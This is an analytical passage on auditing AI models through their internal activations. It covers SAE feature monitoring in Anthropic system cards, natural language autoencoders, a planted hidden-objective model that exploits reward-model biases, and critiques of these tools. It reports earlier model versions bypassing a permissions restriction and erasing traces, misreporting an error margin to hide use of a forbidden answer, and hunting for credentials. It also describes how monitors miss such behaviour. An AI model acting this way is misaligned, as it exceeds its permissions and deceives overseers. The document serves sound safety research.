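On the first set, steering against ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the increase wasn't just due to disturbing the model. The evidence for research sabotage is much weaker, because a few percent of 50 prompts is only one or a few responses.

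A method that doesn't use features also supported the interpretation. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the two models' predictions with the formula

exaggerated logits = new + α(new − old)

With α above zero, the model mentioned being tested more often, and often earlier in its answer.

But steering doesn't show how much the features matter in ordinary use. To test this, Anthropic took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and looked at those that didn't mention a test. Four of the features predicted which of these responses showed misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some of the directions mix recognising a test with behaving well, in which case the labels would omit good behaviour, the part that matters most.

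The comparison found no increase in the activity of features for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic warns that this doesn't rule out strategic deception. The method ranks features by the change in their average activation, so it would miss a deception feature that was equally active in both versions, or one that fired strongly on a single word in a long transcript.

### Claude Opus 4.6: a deception feature with a harmless cause

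Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an example of a reasonable label suggesting the wrong explanation. The researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and attributed it to the tool. Features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model intended to deceive.

An attribution graph estimates how features contribute to each other and to a particular output. In this case, the graph indicated that the model had computed 491 while reading the question and had relied more on that result than on the tool's output. The deception features fired after the model had written 491.

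Two other methods gave evidence that the model then represented its answer as misleading. The researchers used a language model trained to describe activations in words (Anthropic called it an activation oracle and later an activation verbalizer), and its descriptions of the tokens after "491" mentioned deception. They also had the model write the user's next message, and it produced replies like "hmm, are you sure?" So "deception" fairly described what the model had just written, though it did not explain well why the model wrote it.

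An alarm based on that feature would have given someone good reason to read the transcript. Only the attribution graph showed that treating the alarm as a finding about the model's intentions would have been a mistake.

### Claude Mythos Preview: scanning for extreme activations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes the same kind of monitoring on a larger scale. The procedure had these steps:

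1. List concepts in advance, such as deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), unsafe behaviour and distress.
2. Generate pairs of texts with and without each concept, and use them to find the matching SAE features.
3. Add features that came up while studying individual transcripts.
4. Sample transcripts from training at intervals and record each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
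5. Flag a transcript if that activation is in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
6. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and discard groups where the feature fired for an uninteresting reason.
7. Filter the rest for notable behaviour and have people read the most worrying groups.

A flag means only that the activation was unusually high. About 1% of transcripts like those in the calibration set will exceed the threshold for any one feature. With 50 features that fire independently, for example, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would have at least one flag. Longer transcripts give each feature more chances to fire strongly, so they are more likely to be flagged unless the calibration accounts for length.

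Most of the work is therefore in the later steps. The sixth step removes cases where, for example, the model was only reading about deception or writing a story with a deceptive character. A feature labelled "deception" can fire on the topic even when the model isn't deceiving anyone, so the pipeline relies on Claude to tell whether the model is actually being deceptive.

The flagged transcripts included real problems. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched for files about how its work would be scored. In another, features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security fired while the model got around a limit on its tools. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that the monitoring had revealed, but it did not reward or penalise the model for its feature activations.

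A third example is less clear. A bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worries that training on such cases could teach the model to ignore restrictions it internally represents as moral. That worry depends heavily on the label being accurate. If the feature fires on apologies, or on any awkward workaround, the case is much more ordinary.

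### How well were labels like "concealment" tested?

The most serious cases in the card came from earlier versions of the model. In one coding session, the model got around a permissions restriction and arranged for the traces to disappear. In another, it came across an answer it had been told not to look up, used it, and reported a wider margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Features for concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion fired during the cover-ups.

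For each of these features, Anthropic shows text that strongly activates it and words it promotes. The paired texts used to choose some of the monitoring features are further evidence for the labels, because those features had to respond to a concept and not just to the contexts where it usually appears. But the card's account of this work gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate for "concealment", and no test on near misses such as a programmer deleting temporary files for honest reasons.

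The near miss matters in the first case because the model had added a comment giving a technically plausible reason for removing the traces. The verbalizer described the step as a cleanup to avoid detection. The evidence is stronger in the second case because the model wrote openly about how to make its answer look plausible. The features helped to locate and describe the behaviour, but the transcript alone was enough to establish it.

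The verbalizer provides a useful second opinion, but it is not fully independent, because it is itself a version of Claude and reads the same model's activations. Anthropic also warns that it can invent details. The two tools also differed in another session, where an automated check had blocked a risky setting and the model wrote a workaround. Features for secrecy and policy violations fired, while the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. According to Anthropic, the features tracked that the model was getting around a check, not whether it treated doing so as wrong. The label "policy violation" could be accurate whether or not the model treated the workaround as wrong.

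The most surprising result came from steering a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", which was active while the model searched for login credentials it hadn't been given. Steering against the feature reduced the searching, as expected, and the model worked on the task by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards the feature also reduced the searching, because the model stopped and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such a feature made bad behaviour more common, and stronger steering made it less common.

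Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the forbidden act and its badness. If so, removing them to make the model safer would be risky, because the same features may help trigger refusals. Their labels describe reasonably well when the features are active, but nobody could have predicted these effects from the labels. Individual features' effects also often changed during training, so a description of what a feature does may hold for only one version of the model.

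The researchers separately steered many directions to see which changed how often the model took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The directions with reliable effects represented emotions or personality traits. Those for calm and relaxation made destructive actions more common, while those for frustration or caution made them less common. Someone searching for labels like "destructive action" would not have found these directions.

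### What did silence mean in the audits?

The Mythos Preview card interprets a lack of feature activity in two different ways. The leaked answer first appeared because the model had written too broad a search query. No worrying features were active at that point, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the query was an honest mistake. In another transcript, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbalizer mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens, but no SAE feature for awareness of a grader fired. This time Anthropic suspects the SAE was too small to have learned the feature.

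Both readings can be reasonable. In the first case, features for cheating fired as soon as the leaked answer appeared, so the dictionary had features that work on that kind of text. They had not fired earlier, which is some evidence that the model was not already planning to cheat. That evidence would be stronger if anyone had shown that these features also fire when a model plans to cheat, not only when it has just been given the chance. In the second case, nothing indicated that the dictionary had a suitable feature.

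Without the verbalizer, the researchers might have taken the second absence of evidence to mean that there was nothing to find. They also didn't test whether awareness of a grader affected the model's behavior, so even the positive finding is evidence only of what the activations contained, not of why the model acted as it did.

### The hidden-objective game

A fairer test of an auditing tool uses a model with a flaw that the auditors have to discover. Sam Marks and colleagues built such a model in 2025 for an auditing game. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

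The model's hidden objective was to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Its creators first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to find out that the model knows about the biases and is exploiting them, not just notice a symptom such as the chocolate.

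In an earlier study of this model, SAEs helped automated auditors only when the SAE's training data included the invented documents. Auditors using an SAE trained on other data failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the successful SAE may have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating text. An auditor who already suspects the right flaw could search the documents directly, but searching would not reveal a flaw that never appeared in them.

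In their own version of the game, they trained the SAE on general text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited with different sets of tools, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded its reports. Adding the SAE did not reliably raise the success rate for any set. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model's biases, so an auditor reading its labels could find accurate evidence of the symptoms and miss their common cause.

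### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA) as an alternative. It replaces the SAE's list of active features with a short text. One language model, the verbalizer already mentioned, turns an activation into a description. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation and z the description, training reduces the average of

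‖h − R(z)‖²

where R is the reconstructor. This is the first term of the SAE loss, but the sparsity penalty has gone and the code is now in English.

This formula doesn't require the text to make sense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance. Rewording a description or translating it into French reduced this only slightly, which is good evidence that the information is in the text's ordinary meaning and not in a hidden code.

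In the auditing game, auditors with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data. They typically got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. The NLA did not help them find significantly more of the individual biases.

The comparison with the SAE wasn't quite even. Neither tool's training text included the invented documents, but the NLA, unlike the SAE, started as a copy of the corrupted model, which had already learned their contents. An auditor of a real model could use the same advantage, so it is a fair reason to prefer NLAs, but it doesn't show that they read activations better in general. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The choice of layer mattered a lot too, since an NLA trained on a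 later layer named specific biases but never mentioned reward models.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often include false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check such claims and found that general themes were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred over several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for repeated themes and checking anything important by other means.

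The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training. The reconstructor was also only a weak check on those claims. When the researchers deleted one claim at a time, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

The NLA also misses some signs that a model knows it is being tested. The researchers used it to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it, reading the activations at 50 random tokens in each response. The signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. But on the one test where the model often did mention it, the NLA found fewer cases than reading the text did. Even tokens right next to an explicit remark about being tested had descriptions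 that didn't reflect it.

So when an NLA doesn't mention something, that is also only weak evidence that it is absent. An NLA also takes much more compute to run than an SAE, which can scan far more text. The NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. In their example, one part of a description lists words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and the other interprets it as a decision to make bad news sound gentler. The reconstructor may need only the list of words, in which case the interpretation could be false or missing without affecting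 the reconstruction score.

All the claims removed in the deletion experiment were about the input text, and a person can check those against the text anyway. The claims that matter for an audit are about what the model intends or believes, and nobody measured how often those are true. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether safety work can rest on a partly readable dictionary.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of the NLA's descriptions by steering. In one experiment, the model's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers to a user who had asked for an odd one. They edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers earn a penalty, turned both versions back into activations, and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Since the edit didn't mention odd answers, it seems to have changed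 something the choice depended on.

Šekrst and Geld accept the result but not the claim that it reveals a belief, because the edit may have worked like a new instruction. A belief, an instruction and a tendency towards certain answers could all respond to it in the same way. Šekrst and Geld make a similar argument about tests, where the NLA found fewer signs of awareness when prompts were more realistic. A state that responds only to artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern.

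How much this matters depends on the purpose. If a company wants to know whether its test results will carry over to real use, a state that registers artificial prompts and makes the model behave better is a problem whether or not anyone calls it a belief. But if the company wants to know whether a model is deceiving its developers, it has to distinguish "this text involves deception" from "the model intends to deceive." Opus 4.6's wrong tool report shows that SAE labels are open to the same objection.

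Šekrst and Geld's more serious complaint is that researchers can check an NLA's account of a rhyme or a language error by other methods, but may have no known answer to compare with its account of a hidden goal in a real model. They therefore propose that auditors report claims about what a state is separately from claims about what it does, and treat claims about what it does as hypotheses until they are tested by intervention. They would also have auditors publish the rate of false claims about the input text, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check.

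### Do several weak tools make a strong one?

The best argument for using partial tools is that a correct lead is valuable even if its source is unreliable. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a feature for Russia fired near the start of the message, and the verbalizer's output suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this led the team to look for, and find, training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Anyone inspecting that data can see the fault without relying on the labels.

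SAEs suit the first stage of such work because they take little enough compute to run on a lot of text. An auditor can scan with features, use an NLA on the passages that stand out, and save attribution graphs and steering for the few cases that matter. The Mythos Preview card doesn't establish how much the scan adds. Its account of the monitoring includes no comparison with a language model that only reads the same transcripts for suspicious behaviour, and several of the incidents were visible in the text.

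Combining tools also helps less than it seems to if they miss the same problems. Suppose an SAE and an NLA each miss 30% of hidden problems. If their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 9%. If they miss the same problems, for instance because neither can read the layer where the model represents them, together they will still miss 30%. Anthropic's pipeline has several possible sources of shared error, since versions of Claude filter the transcripts, write the descriptions and are the models under investigation.

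Vivid labels add to the risk. Calling a feature "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" rather than "fires on some apologies and workarounds" makes it sound like a discovery about the model's character. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator will treat a fluent description as testimony, or its absence as proof of innocence. The developers' own documents are more careful, but their caveats are easy to lose when someone else repeats the finding.

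Auditors can plant problems in a model and count how many they find, which partly measures how far to trust an audit that finds nothing. If an audit finds all of 30 planted problems, it probably misses fewer than about 10% of problems of that kind. The SAE trained on general text did badly on the one planted objective described here, which is a strong reason not to clear a model based on such an SAE alone. Even a better score would apply only to problems like the planted ones, and a model that had learned on its own to hide something might hide it quite differently.
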